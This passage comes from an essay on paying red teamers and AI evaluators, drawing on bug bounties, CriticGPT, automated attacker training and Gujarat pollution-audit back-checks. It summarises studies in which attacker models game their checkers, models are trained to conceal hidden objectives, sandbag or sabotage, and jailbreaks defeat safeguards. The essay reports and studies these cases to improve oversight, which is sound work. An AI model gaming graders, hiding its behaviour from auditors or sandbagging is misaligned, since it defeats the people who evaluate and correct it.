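Rewarding novelty has a drawback too. Old attacks sometimes start working again when a company retrains its model, but testers will stop trying them if they earn nothing for it. The company can easily automate tests of known attacks and save the novelty bonus for people.

The purpose of red teaming is to get weaknesses repaired, and testers who are paid when a repair works will write clearer reports and answer the engineers' questions. But paying only for repairs makes testers' income depend on whether the engineers have time to make them. It also discourages work on problems with no known fix, as OpenAI's bounty rules already do. The last row of the table is a reasonable compromise. Most of the payment depends on how serious the weakness is, and testers receive a smaller part once somebody else has repeated the attack and seen it fail.

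### Red teams on the payroll

Long before chatbots, companies had permanent security red teams that attacked their own networks as an intruder would. A good red team nearly always gets in eventually, so its success rate is a poor measure of the company's security. Security teams often measure how long the defenders took to notice the intruder, how long they took to respond, and whether the same attack works again after the repair. These measures are more useful for deciding what to fix than whom to promote, because they depend on the defence at least as much as on the red team.

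Much of a red team's value is also hard to count. Tava (2026), in *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming*, cites lessons from testing more than 100 AI products that emphasise human judgement as essential to the work. A red teamer uses judgement to decide which attacks are worth trying and to recognise when a successful one doesn't matter, but neither is counted as a success.

Suppose a company offers its red team a $5,000 bonus if it breaks a safeguard during a quarter. Making small changes to a familiar attack has an 80% chance of working, and developing a new kind of attack has a 20% chance. The familiar attack is worth $4,000 to the team on average and the new one $1,000, even though the new one would teach the company much more. If the team has time for both, it will probably start with the familiar attack, and if that succeeds, the team has no financial reason to try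 the new one.

The same bonus discourages red teams from helping the defenders. A team that finds two weaknesses can save one for next quarter. It can also describe a weakness so narrowly that the engineers block one version of the attack and leave the others open. Neither requires lying, and a busy team can easily find good reasons to put off writing a full report.

A bonus should reward prompt reports, because delay can be dangerous. Clymer and colleagues simulated what would happen if a universal jailbreak suddenly defeated a deployed model's safeguards. With their made-up example inputs, the risk took three months to cross the developer's limit. The developer allows itself one month to respond, which leaves two months of slack. A red team that withheld such a jailbreak until the next quarter could use up all of that slack.

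If attackers and defenders share a bonus when fewer attacks succeed, the bonus rewards passing, and the red team could earn it by attacking less hard. Paying for the repair of a specific weakness avoids this, because the red team must first show that the attack works.

Dropping the weakest performers is also riskier with permanent staff than with contractors. Employees competing to keep their jobs have a reason to hide their methods from each other, and a red team learns a lot by sharing half-finished ideas. Staff can usually do more than find attacks, so a company that dismisses someone for a low score might lose the person who writes its best test plans.

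### OpenAI's critic

The developer of an AI red team decides which results to reward, and training strengthens the behavior that earns the most reward. Unlike human testers, the AI has no income or reputation to protect. Researchers can therefore use AI red teams to study ways of rewarding fault-finding that would be slow and expensive to try on people.

OpenAI did some of this in 2024 with CriticGPT, a model trained to find mistakes in computer code written by ChatGPT. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024), contractors added subtle bugs to the code and recorded their changes. They then compared several critiques of the altered code and rated each one on whether it caught the planted bug, missed anything serious, or included false or trivial complaints, and on how helpful it was overall. The researchers trained a second model, called a reward model,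 to predict the overall ratings, and trained CriticGPT to score well with it.

Planting bugs gave the raters something definite to check. Without a known bug, they might overlook what a critique had missed or be unable to verify an obscure claim. Critics trained without planted bugs did much worse.

CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than human contractors. The contractors had a median of five years' experience with Python, the language of most of the code, and spent about 50 minutes on each review. Raters also preferred CriticGPT's critiques to human ones 63% of the time when the mistakes were ChatGPT's own rather than planted. McAleese and colleagues say that some people could surely have beaten CriticGPT, and that many of the contractors lacked the specialist knowledge for particular tasks.

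OpenAI also tried the critic on ChatGPT training answers that a human had already rated "flawless", most of which weren't code. When the critic reported a problem, contractors reviewed the answer again alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, they agreed that the critic had found a problem that substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated flawless answers without a critique, only 6% got a similarly poor rating. The comparison favors the critic a little because the 24% covers only answers it had picked out, though picking out the right answers is a large part of an inspector's job.

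The critic also invented bugs, much more often than people did but less often than ordinary ChatGPT. Critiques that made more claims caught more real bugs but also included more false ones, and models that invented bugs more often also caught more real ones.

McAleese and colleagues found a way to adjust this balance without retraining the critic. They had it write many critiques of the same code and picked the one with the highest value of

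reward model's score + bonus × number of passages criticised.

The bonus works like a bounty for each complaint. Suppose one critique scores 2.0 and criticises two passages, while another scores 1.4 and criticises five. With a bonus of 0.1 per passage, the short critique scores higher, 2.2 to 1.9. With a bonus of 0.3, the long one scores higher, 2.9 to 2.6. Raising the bonus therefore helps the company find more real bugs but also produces more false alarms, and McAleese and colleagues didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT. The best setting depends on how much harm a missed bug does and how much time people have to check complaints.

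People and CriticGPT did better together. Contractors who could delete bad complaints from the critic's draft and add their own caught about as many bugs as the critic did alone, and reported fewer bugs that didn't exist. CriticGPT was from the GPT-4 generation and worked on short pieces of code, so today's models would do far better, but a developer still has to decide how many false alarms to accept for each real fault.

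### Paying for variety

Critics comment on existing work, but an automated red team has to create its own attacks. *Diverse and Effective Red Teaming with Auto-generated Rewards and Multi-step Reinforcement Learning* shows how badly this can go when the reward depends only on success. In it, Beutel, Xiao and colleagues (2024) used several different rewards to train attackers the size of GPT-3.5 to make GPT-4 Turbo produce unsafe answers. They measured variety by how much an attacker's attempts differed in style, with higher numbers meaning more variety.

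| Reward | Successful attacks | Variety of style |
|---|---|---|
| None, just an example to follow | 1% | 0.67 |
| Success only | 96% | 0.05 |
| Success, with a penalty for resembling earlier attacks | 69% | 0.21 |
| Success for many different goals, with a bonus for new styles | 79% | 0.48 |

The attacker trained on success alone had learned one attack and kept repeating it. A manager who looked only at the success rate would have called it the best of the four red teams, but the company would have learned about little more than one weakness.

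In the method in the last row, the attacker gets several tries at each goal. Its style bonus is 1 minus the similarity between the new attempt and the most similar earlier one. Beutel and colleagues multiply this bonus by the reward for success. If they added the two, a completely new attack that failed could earn as much as an exact repeat that worked. When they multiply, both earn almost nothing, so the attacker has to be both successful and original.

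The attackers still found ways around the rules. They could make attacks look different by adding meaningless text, so the researchers added a penalty for length. The reward for success was the average of two grades, one for producing unsafe text of any kind and one for achieving the specific goal the attacker had been given. The attackers mostly pursued the first and ignored the second. Those trained with several tries achieved the specific goal in only 3% of attempts. Holmstrom and Milgrom's theory predicts the same behaviour from employees paid separately for an easy task and a hard one.

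Variety is hard to measure. The attacker on the third row scored as reasonably varied, but people who read its attacks found them fairly uniform. The attacker on the last row was judged by the measure it was trained on, which makes that score less reliable. On a broader measure of variety, it still did much better than the attacker trained on success alone, scoring 0.14 against 0.02. Results varied a lot between training runs.

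Later researchers have had mixed results with bonuses for variety. Padmakumar, Derczynski and colleagues (2026), in *Training a General Purpose Automated Red Teaming Model*, trained small attacker models at NVIDIA and rewarded them for producing attacks unlike a set of earlier ones. In one setup, the bonus slightly reduced success on the goals used in training but improved both variety and success on new goals. In another, training collapsed and the attackers hardly ever succeeded. The researchers couldn't explain the collapse, but they had weighted the rewards for variety and success equally and suspected that a different balance might have helped. *Eliciting Language Model Behaviors with Investigator Agents* (2025) describes a simpler approach, which trains attackers one after another and penalises each for reusing strategies that earlier ones found.

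Padmakumar and colleagues also saw an attacker exploit its checker. One of the attacker's goals was to get a model to write malicious software, but the automatic checker tested only whether the answer contained code. The attacker learned to ask for vaguely described, fairly innocent scripts, which the checker counted as successes. The checker also overlooked code in some programming languages, so it marked some real successes as failures. Training the attacker on many goals at once, with a list of questions for judging each, seemed to reduce the exploitation. Training for longer didn't always help, because success on some new goals peaked early and then fell as the attacker adapted to its training goals.

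### A target that keeps changing

Bonuses for variety are meant to correct a reward that favours repetition. The alternative is to fix each weakness as the attacker finds it, so that repeating the same attack no longer earns a reward.

*Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025) compared training an attacker against a fixed defender with training it against one that changed. Against the fixed defender, 86.3% of the attacker's attempts ended up using the same tactic. When one model played both attacker and defender and learned from both roles, no tactic made up more than 30% of the attacks. The attacker then used the equivalent of 4.6 equally common tactics, up from 1.9 against the fixed defender.

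Their attacker also earned a reward when the defender refused a harmless request. It would be sensible to pay human red teams for finding such refusals too. If testers earn money only for getting harmful answers, the builders can beat them by making the model refuse nearly everything, and no tester is paid to report it.

A changing defender isn't always enough to keep attacks varied. Tava trained an attacker for 12 rounds, rewarding it only for success and updating the defender once per round. In each of three runs, the attacker's first-try success rate against the original defender rose from 4% or less to between 58% and 85%, while its attacks lost 37% to 39% of their variety. One broad type of disguise grew from 14% of successful attacks early in training to 63% at the end. Longer texts tend to look more alike on Tava's measure, and the attacks had grown longer, but variety still fell by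 about 30% among attacks of similar length.

In two of the three runs, variety rose before it fell. After one or two updates, it was 41% higher than at the start in one run and 66% higher in the other. None of the three runs met Tava's full test for a loss of variety until the last round. Anyone who had tried the reward for only a few rounds might have concluded that it was harmless. Tava stopped training partly for budget reasons, after seeing variety fall below the chosen threshold, so the final drop in variety may be somewhat overstated.

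Tava's experiment had no comparison with an unchanging defender. A related study, *Tracing Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (2026), found that updating the defender only delayed the narrowing, which had occurred by the 24th round of training whether or not the defender was learning. Liu and colleagues got a better result, perhaps because their model practised both attacking and defending and reasoned privately before each move. Of the versions they tested, the one without private reasoning produced the least varied attacks.

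### Automated auditors

An attacker usually knows what it is trying to make a model do, but an auditor has to work out whether the model has a problem at all. The auditor's task is closer to what a company wants from its best human testers. *AuditBench* (2026) tests automated auditors on 56 models that researchers gave hidden bad habits and trained not to confess. The researchers know each model's problem, so they can score an auditor on whether it finds that problem and give no credit for a list of plausible suspicions.

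Tools that did well when tested alone often failed to help the auditor that used them. The most helpful tools used other models to write a wide range of questions for the suspect model. The auditor's success also depended heavily on how the researchers implanted the habit and how thoroughly they trained the model to hide it. An auditor with a good record on easy cases may therefore do badly on hard ones.

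A tool's own score can differ from how useful it is to the auditor, which suggests that paying red team members for their individual results is risky. A red teamer with many findings may add little that the team didn't already have, while a colleague who suggests unusual questions may have few findings but help everyone else succeed.

### Which lessons carry over to people

People will also repeat what works if they are paid for it. They get bored, though, and like to impress each other, which probably gives a human team more variety than its bonus alone would. So a success bonus would probably reduce variety less among people than in these experiments. But a human red team with a tight deadline may have little time for curiosity.

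Repairing weaknesses quickly should work at least as well with people as with models. When a person's favourite attack stops working, they will usually try something else, and they don't need thousands of failures to learn that the old attack is useless. This supports the frequent patches in Clymer and colleagues' plan. Defenders can do a lot to keep a red team inventive, but only if they have the staff to make the repairs.

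Companies can also multiply rewards in their bonus formulas. If a company pays separately for the number, severity and novelty of findings, testers have an incentive to pursue whichever is easiest. If it multiplies the three, a trivial finding earns little, however original it is. But multiplication makes pay more volatile, because a single zero reduces the whole bonus to zero. A model can still be trained with volatile rewards, though Beutel and colleagues found that rewards too close to zero hurt learning. An employee may look for another job, so a company should combine such a formula with a good wage.

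Human and machine red teams both need graders who have no stake in the result. OpenAI's contractors tended to rate critiques they had written higher than independent raters did, even though their job was just to give an honest rating. A tester whose bonus depends on the severity of their findings will have a stronger reason to overrate them.

A company could test a new bonus formula on an AI red team before offering it to staff. If the model learns to earn the bonus with padding, near-copies or harmless answers that fool the grader, people will probably find the same gaps eventually, and the company can close them before any money is at stake. A formula that passes this test may still fail with people, because they may own shares in the company, have friends on the safeguards team or save a good attack for next quarter's bonus. Testing with a model trained on individual attacks wouldn't reveal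 these problems.

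## Paying testers for accuracy

Paying testers for accuracy, as measured by a later independent check, is meant to remove the temptation to exaggerate failures for a findings bonus or ignore them for a passing bonus. A tester then loses money for either clearing a dangerous model or raising a false alarm.

The best evidence comes from pollution audits in India, where researchers and a regulator tried something close to this in a randomised experiment.

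### Pollution audits in Gujarat

Since 1996 the state of Gujarat has required many of its dirtier factories to submit a yearly pollution audit. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. On paper, auditors could lose their licence for inaccurate reports, and no firm could audit the same plant for more than three years in a row. But *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports that factories paid about $480 for an audit, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about $800. At that price, auditors were probably skipping some measurements and making up the numbers.

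The two-year experiment covered all 473 plants that needed such an audit in two industrial regions. The researchers randomly assigned about half the plants to a new system with four parts.

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditor a flat fee of about $900.
- Engineering colleges repeated a random 20% of the auditors' readings without warning, usually within a couple of weeks.
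- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings were close to the colleges' readings.

The colleges also made unannounced visits to some plants under the old system and found that 29% of audit readings there falsely showed a plant to be within a legal limit. For soot and dust, auditors reported that 7% of plants were over the limit, but the colleges found that 59% were. Auditors most often reported a narrow pass. They put 73% of plants between three-quarters of the limit and the limit itself, while the colleges found only 19% in that range.

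The new system cut false reports of compliance by about 80% but didn't end them. Auditors still placed 39% of plants in that narrow band for soot and dust, compared with 14% in the colleges' readings.

Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more pollution at the plants under the new rules. The improvement therefore can't have come only from honest firms joining the scheme. Likewise, an AI company's test reports may be unreliable because ordinary people are working under bad incentives, and replacing those people without changing the incentives might achieve little.

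Average pollution from the factories also fell by 0.21 standard deviations (a standard deviation measures how widely readings vary). The estimate depends partly on a few very dirty plants under the old system. Capping the most extreme 1% of readings reduces it to 0.11, though Duflo and colleagues think those readings were genuine.

Nearly all the improvement came from the worst polluters, and the share of readings within the limits hardly changed. The regulator seldom threatened to close plants or cut off their power unless they were far over the limit, so plants slightly over it had little to fear from an honest report. Accurate reports of dangerous AI models will likewise have little effect if nobody acts on them.

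### How much the accuracy pay did

The researchers tested the four changes together, so the experiment can't show what paying auditors for accuracy would have done by itself. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they doubted that some changes would work alone. For example, if plants had still chosen their auditors, auditors would still have benefited from a reputation for leniency, despite the back-checks.

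The evidence for the effect of accuracy pay alone comes from its timing. Under the new system, the pollution auditors reported gradually declined during the first year, probably because plants were getting cleaner. It jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations at the start of the second year, when accuracy pay began. There was no such jump for plants under the old system.

That is suggestive, but other things changed at the same time. The researchers had just shown auditors how the pay formula would have scored their first-year readings, so the auditors also learned how closely their work was being checked. The number of firms working under the new system rose from 18 to 27. Auditors were also already reporting much more pollution under the new system in the first year, when accuracy didn't affect their pay. Independence and unannounced checks may explain most of the improvement.

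An AI company shouldn't copy two features of the pay formula. First, the formula ranked the auditors, paying about $1,050 per audit to the most accurate half, $800 to the next quarter and $700 to the rest. Under a ranking, half the auditors get the top rate even if they all cheat equally, and some get the bottom rate even if they are all honest. Second, the formula averaged the differences across pollutants, so an auditor could apparently offset an understated reading for one pollutant with an overstated one for another. A fixed standard of accuracy, applied to each test separately, would avoid both problems.

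### Paying for a probability

The auditors in Gujarat reported measurements, but AI evaluators often have to report a judgement, such as the chance that a model could help a novice make a weapon. A proper scoring rule is a way of paying for such judgements. It sets the pay so that testers expect to earn the most by reporting the probability they actually believe. One common rule is

pay = 100 − 100 × (reported probability − outcome)²,

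where the outcome is 1 if the failure turns out to be real and 0 if it doesn't. Suppose a tester thinks there is a 30% chance that a model has a serious failure.

| Tester reports | Pay if the failure is real | Pay if it isn't | Expected pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 100 | 70 |
| 20% | 36 | 96 | 78 |
| 30% | 51 | 91 | 79 |
| 60% | 84 | 64 | 70 |
| 100% | 100 | 0 | 30 |

The tester does best by reporting honestly but loses little by lying slightly. Reporting 20% when they believe 30% lowers their expected score by only 1 point. If each point is worth $100, the tester gives up $100 on average to please a manager who would much prefer 20%. A penalty this small can't offset a $40,000 launch bonus, so a company that wants honest probabilities has to remove the bonus first.

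The rule also rewards careful testing, because a tester who knows more can make a more confident and more accurate report. In the earlier example, careful testing finds a failure 80% of the time, cursory testing finds it 20% of the time, and careful testing costs the tester 5. If the chance of a failure is 30%, a careful tester expects to earn about 94 and a cursory one about 82, so the gain of about 12 exceeds the added cost.

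If the chance is only 5%, however, a careful tester expects about 99 and a careless one about 96. That difference no longer covers the cost of careful testing, and the company would have to multiply the whole payment by about 1.75 to cover it. Rare failures weaken this reward much as they weaken a bonus for findings. They also let someone who tests nothing and always reports 5% average about 95. To offset this, the company can take most of the guaranteed amount out of the tester's salary.

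### When most failures never surface

A scoring rule needs an outcome to score, and in AI testing the outcome often stays hidden. Suppose that only a fifth of real failures are ever found, and that the company counts a model as sound if nobody has found a failure after a year. If the chance of a failure is 30%, the chance that the company will record one is only 6%. A tester can then expect to earn about 94 by reporting 6%, but only about 89 by reporting the true 30%.

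So the best-paid report is 6%, even though the tester believes 30%. A company that releases any model with less than a 10% chance of serious failure would release this one. In general, the best-paid report is

tester's real estimate × share of failures that surface.

Reviewers could divide by that share to recover the tester's real estimate, but they would have to know how many failures never surface.

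Testers' accuracy is even harder to judge when a model is withheld, because its failures then never appear. A rule that counts a model as safe when no failures appear would penalise the tester for a warning that may have prevented a disaster.

Back-checks solve much of this problem because an independent team deliberately looks for the failure. If that team would find 90% of real failures, the report that pays testers best rises to 27%, which is close enough to the truth to be useful. But the company has to choose at random which reports to check. If it checks only the alarming ones, testers can write clean reports without risk. If it checks only released models, it will learn nothing about the warnings it acted on.

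### Back-checking an AI evaluation

Some back-checks should be easier for AI companies than for pollution inspectors, because a chimney's emissions can change from day to day, while a company can keep an exact copy of a model and test it again months later.

A checker who just reruns the same test can miss poor elicitation. If an evaluator gave the model poor tools and got a low score, a colleague using the same tools will get the same low score and confirm a worthless result. To judge elicitation, the checker has to make a fresh attempt with different tools, and preferably with more time.

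A company can back-check only a sample of tests. If it checks 20% of them, someone who skips ten tests has an 89% chance of having at least one of those checked. Someone who skips only one will probably not be caught, so the penalty has to be larger than the saving. If skipping a test saves $1,000 worth of work, the expected penalty exceeds the saving only when the penalty is above $5,000. If the checker notices only half of the skipped tests it checks, the penalty has to be above $10,000. Fines that large would frighten honest testers too, so it is probably better to check more often and penalise less.

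Automated testers need checking as well. *AI safety at the frontier paper highlights of April 2026* describes a recent test of four Anthropic models in which human reviewers found that every case of unprompted sabotage flagged by an AI grader was a false alarm. A company that had paid for those findings without reviewing them would have paid only for false alarms.

Honest testers can also get very different results. Slater, Lundqvist and colleagues (2026), in *Audit tools of the trade*, studied Petri, a tool in which one AI model stages situations for a target model and a panel of AI judges scores the target's behaviour. They varied only the background material they gave the auditing model. In one pairing, adding real software code for inspiration cut the average score for reward hacking from 4.8 to 1.3 on a ten-point scale. In another, adding records of the target's past behaviour, with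 a summary of the test they came from, raised the average from 1.7 to 6.1. The summary alone produced most of that increase. Agreement between the judges was only moderate, at 0.63 to 0.75 on a measure where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

If one tester reports 1.3 and an equally careful checker with a different set-up gets 4.8, paying for agreement will punish somebody for the set-up they used. Testers would soon learn to guess and copy the checker's preferred set-up. A fairer rule is to count only failures that someone can demonstrate. If the checker finds a failure that the tester missed and can reproduce it, the tester loses pay. If the tester has demonstrated a failure that the checker can't find independently, the checker should rerun the tester's demonstration before calling it a false alarm.

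The checker can have bad incentives too. The colleges in Gujarat never audited the kind of plant they were checking, so they had no customers to protect. Even so, Duflo and colleagues warn that back-checkers might start colluding with auditors over a longer period. Shah, Irpan and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2025) have a related worry about shared blind spots. In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, they recommend separating the red team from the people who build the safeguards, for instance by using outside partners. It makes sense to separate testers from checkers too, since people who trained together are likely to overlook the same things.

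A company can have a third party review a sample of its back-checks. If the company back-checks 20% of tests and the third party reviews 20% of those back-checks, only 4% of tests are checked a third time. The company can also test the checkers by giving them a model with a known flaw.

### Planted faults and auditing games

A seeded fault is one that somebody plants on purpose, so the company knows the right answer before the tester starts. AI researchers use seeded faults in an exercise called an auditing game. One team trains a model to behave badly in some hidden way, and other teams try to find out what is wrong with it.

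Samuel Marks and colleagues ran the best-known auditing game in 2025. They trained a model to pursue an objective that involved reward hacking, then trained it to conceal that objective. Three of the four teams found the objective, according to *AuditBench*. This showed that skilled auditors could uncover a concealed objective, but one game can't establish how often they would. Three successes in four attempts are compatible with a true success rate between about 20% and 99%.

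Better numbers are hard to get from people because nobody can replay the game after learning the answer, whereas AI auditors can start afresh each time. Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes one that won Marks's game in 13% of attempts, and in 42% when the company ran many copies in parallel and combined their findings. Another agent found seven of ten planted behaviours, but it also produced many suspicious transcripts for people to read.

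If every model in an auditing game is hiding its abilities, the game rewards auditors for being suspicious. Taylor, Black and colleagues (2025) addressed this in *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* by adding decoys. They gave auditors five models. Some hid their abilities during tests, while the decoys performed normally but had odd habits, such as overusing double negatives. The auditors misjudged most of the models and raised several false alarms over the decoys. Without the decoys, they would have seemed much more accurate than they were.

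The auditors found that training a model on a single correct answer to a test question restored the full performance of every model that had been hiding its abilities. The training also improved some of the honest models, so it couldn't reliably show which ones had been sandbagging. But for a company running a dangerous-capability evaluation, restoring performance matters more than detecting sandbagging, because the company mainly wants to know how much the model can do.

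Taylor and colleagues asked auditors for probabilities, but their rule for winning would make a bad pay formula. To win, the auditors had to assign a probability of at least 90% to every model that was sandbagging and at most 50% to every model that wasn't. An auditor who honestly reported 70% for any model would lose whether or not it was sandbagging. Under a proper scoring rule, 70% would be that auditor's best report.

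In January 2026, Anthropic tested its own auditing process in a similar way. For *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026) trained three models to sabotage the company's work, for example by deleting data, and mixed them with two harmless ones. A researcher who does this job in the company's real audits judged all five correctly within two hours, with help from an automated auditor. The researcher put the chance of sabotage above 97% for the saboteurs and below 50% for the harmless models. Under the scoring rule above, the researcher would have scored more than 99.9 for each saboteur and at least 75 for each harmless model, losing some points for uncertainty about the harmless ones.

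The automated auditor alone caught only one of the three saboteurs. It had recorded clear evidence against the other two, but lost that evidence when summarising thousands of transcripts. The human found it by reading the transcripts with the most worrying scores. The test was fairly easy, because Treutlein and colleagues hadn't trained the saboteurs to hide what they were doing.

Hidden behaviour is much harder to find. In *AuditBench*, a basic AI auditor identified the planted behaviour in about 36% of its attempts, and the best extra tool raised that to 58%. An attempt counted as a success if any of the auditor's ten guesses was right. This rule is reasonable for comparing tools, but paying testers by it would encourage them to submit ten suspicions every time.

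These games measure how good auditors are, which a company needs to know before it can pay them based on their performance. The games weren't designed to test whether such pay would make auditors better.

### How planted faults can mislead

Planted faults are often easier to find than real ones. *Evaluating Synthetic Bugs* (2022) found that eight automated bug-finding programs typically took less time to find planted bugs in ordinary software than real ones. Planted faults in AI models may also be easier to find, because narrow training to instil one bad habit tends to leave traces that auditors can detect, while a bad habit that emerged during normal training might be more diffuse.

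Planting faults to estimate how many real ones a tester missed can give a company far too much confidence if the planted faults are easier to find. Suppose the company plants ten faults, and a tester finds eight of them along with 12 real ones. If real faults are as easy to find as planted ones, the tester catches 80% of them, so there are about 15 and the tester missed about three. If the tester catches only 40% of the real ones, there are about 30 and the tester missed about 18.

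The number of planted faults matters too. In *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025), AI models reviewed code files containing different numbers of known flaws. In files written in C, Llama 3.3 70B found 94% of the flaws when there was one per file but only 46% when there were nine. These are old models, but people may also relax after finding a flaw. A tester who always finds a single planted fault could still miss most of the faults in a model that has many.

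Scores based on only a few planted faults are also unreliable. A tester who catches half of all planted faults will catch all three in a three-fault test about one time in eight. A company should combine results from many tests before it bases anyone's pay on them.

Testers will sometimes find a real problem while looking for a planted one. *AuditBench* acknowledges that its models had existing quirks besides the planted ones, which made it harder to decide who had won the research game. For a company, though, a real problem may be the most useful thing a test finds. Testers should earn at least as much for a real problem as for a planted one, or they will learn to ignore anything that looks accidental.

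For tests of dangerous abilities, a company could use an existing result in place of a planted fault, such as METR's high score with Claude Sonnet 3.6 on AI research tasks. Once one team has shown that a model can do something, the company can give the same model to other evaluators without telling them the score and see how close they get. This measures elicitation directly without anyone having to train a model to misbehave. The method works only until the score becomes widely known.

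### Estimating what two teams missed

A company can also estimate how many failures remain by comparing what two teams found. Suppose one red team finds 20 failures in a model, another finds 15, and ten appear on both lists. The second team found ten of the first team's 20, so it seems to catch about half of what is there. If its 15 failures are half of the total, there are 30 in all. The formula is

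estimated total = first team's findings × second team's findings / shared findings.

The teams found 25 different failures between them (20 + 15 − 10), so about five remain. Biologists use the same method to estimate animal populations, by marking the animals they catch and seeing how many of those turn up in a second catch.

The estimate is rough. A standard margin-of-error calculation puts the total between about 23 and 36. The teams have already found 25, so anywhere from none to about 11 might be left.

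The method also estimates the share of failures that each team finds. The first team found ten of the second team's 15 failures, or 67%, and the second found 50% of the first team's. Each team's findings test the other team as seeded faults would, except that they are real failures. A company could use these percentages to help set bonuses.

The calculation depends on several assumptions:

- The teams work independently.
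- Every failure is equally easy to find.
- Nobody repairs or changes the model between the two searches.
- Every reported failure is real.
- The company can tell when two reports describe the same failure.

The assumption that every failure is equally easy to find is almost always false. Suppose a model has 20 easy failures, each of which either team finds 70% of the time, and 20 hard ones, each of which either team finds 5% of the time. Each team will find about 15 failures, nearly all of them easy, and about ten of these will be the same for both teams. The formula then gives a total of about 23. Together the teams have found about 20 different failures, so the company will think that about three remain, when about 20 do.

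The usual error is therefore to underestimate how many failures remain, which is more dangerous than overestimating. The underestimate is larger when teams use the same methods, because they find and miss the same failures. The estimate can also be too high. This happens when one team attacks only the chatbot and the other only the coding tool, because few of their findings will overlap. It also happens when teams count false alarms as failures, or count two differently worded jailbreaks separately when both exploit the same weakness.

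*Estimating the agent actions that no log recorded* (Theodoro, 2026) shows how badly shared blind spots can distort the result. The study used this kind of method to estimate how many actions by AI agents were missing from computer logs. Two of the logs tended to fail at the same moment. With those two alone, the estimated range included the true number in only 10 of 277 runs, when it should have done so in about 95% of them. Adding a different sort of record, which showed what had changed by the end of the run, raised that to 269 runs.

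In some of Theodoro's simulations, the logs were a fifth more likely to lose actions that the end-of-run record also couldn't show. The estimated range then included the true number only 19% of the time, yet it was barely wider than before. A company therefore can't tell from the estimate whether it is reliable. It has to look at how the teams work, and should choose teams with different training and tools.

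Incentives can also distort the estimate. If the first team in the example quietly passes five of its findings to the second, the second team's list grows to 20 and the shared findings to 15. The estimated total falls to about 27, so only about two failures seem to remain undiscovered. Both teams look more thorough and the model looks safer, but nobody has found anything new. The company should collect each team's list before the teams can compare notes, although they lose some of the benefits of collaboration until the count is over.

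### What checking costs

In Gujarat, the benefits of checking seem to have outweighed the costs. Duflo and colleagues tentatively estimate that the new system cost about $1,300 per plant, including what factories spent to reduce pollution, and produced benefits worth about $7,300. Those figures depend on strong assumptions about how much harm the pollution does.

An AI company can also afford the auditors' time. Taylor and colleagues allowed their auditors 240 person-hours to examine five models in the main game, which would cost $18,000 at $75 an hour, excluding the work of creating the models. Skilled people and time before a launch are harder to find than money. Someone who spends a week back-checking an old evaluation can't spend that week testing the new model, and a laboratory trial that takes months can't be repeated in the two weeks before a release. The company may have to settle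 for having an outsider watch some of the trial's sessions and mark the results again.

Testers can't be paid for being right about the worst dangers, because there is no known correct answer to compare their results with. Shah and colleagues point out that developers can't wait for severe harms to happen before deciding how to prevent them. A back-check can show that a second team also failed to get a model to complete a set of biology tasks. But if those tasks have little to do with a real attack, both teams will misjudge the danger even though their task results are accurate.

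Companies can still pay for accuracy on narrower questions whose answers can be checked. For example, an evaluator could estimate the probability that another team, with two more months and better tools, will get the model past a particular score. This is close to what a reviewer wants to know about a clean result, and the company can find out the answer without releasing the model.

Paying testers for accuracy still leaves Holmstrom and Milgrom's problem of work that nobody can measure. An evaluator who spends a month working out a new way that a model could cause harm may produce a well-argued memo that no back-check can confirm or refute. The evaluator would earn more by spending that month predicting test scores.

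## Flat pay, independence and outside evaluators

Any scheme that pays for results favours results that somebody can check. An employer can instead remove the tester's stake in the outcome by paying a fixed salary, protecting the tester's job, and making sure the tester doesn't gain from a launch or lose from a delay. Many countries pay judges this way for much the same reason.

### What a flat salary changes

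In the earlier example, a $50,000 bonus for a pass left careful testers $14,000 worse off than careless ones. On a flat salary, they are only $5,000 worse off, the cost of the extra care. They have no financial reason to hide a failure, but they also have no financial reason to look for one.

Professional pride, worry about what the model might do, or some other motive has to make up the $5,000. If the model has a 30% chance of a serious failure, finding one has to matter to the tester as much as a bonus of about $28,000, the smallest that made careful testing worthwhile in that example. With the pass bonus, it would have to matter as much as $78,000. Flat pay therefore lets a company rely on ordinarily conscientious people, but they need much stronger motivation when failures are rare. If the chance of a failure is 5%, finding one has to matter as much as a bonus of about $167,000.

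The pollution auditors in Gujarat reported much more honestly when they were paid a flat fee from a central fund, even before accuracy affected their pay. But they knew that someone might repeat their measurements, so this doesn't show that flat pay works without checks. An AI company that pays flat salaries can supervise effort in other ways, such as by having a second team review the test plan and read the logs.

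Flat pay for testers also doesn't change the incentives of the people who decide what they test. Williams and Scurrell (2026) argue in *The Watchtower Imperative* that companies design internal evaluations to confirm that a product is ready, not to find as many failures as possible. They offer no data, but this could happen even if every tester earned a flat salary, because the manager who approves the test plan may still want the product to launch.

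### Shares in the company

Staff at AI companies often own shares or options, which can be worth far more than a bonus. A tester with $3 million in shares loses $60,000 if a delayed launch lowers the share price by 2%. That is more than the $40,000 launch bonus in the hypothetical contract, even if no one intended the shares to reward a launch. The amounts can grow quickly as a company prepares to go public. Anthropic's planned listing could value it at more than $2 trillion, according to *应对AI风险，Anthropic向外部AI监督机构开放类员工访问权限* (2026), a report by the Chinese news outlet IT之家, and the company is under pressure to assure investors that safety problems won't get in the way.

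Unlike a launch bonus, shares give testers a reason to prevent a disaster that would ruin the company. But a disaster affects the share price only through what it costs the company, which could be very little if investigators never traced an attack back to the model.

Shares can also discourage people from speaking after they leave. In May 2024 Kelsey Piper reported in Vox that OpenAI required departing employees to sign an agreement that forbade them ever to criticise the company or to mention that the agreement existed. People who refused could lose vested equity, meaning shares they had already earned. Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher who refused, said the equity had made up about 85% of his family's net worth. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the company had never taken back anyone's vested equity and that he was embarrassed by the clause. OpenAI then dropped the terms and released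 most former employees from their promises.

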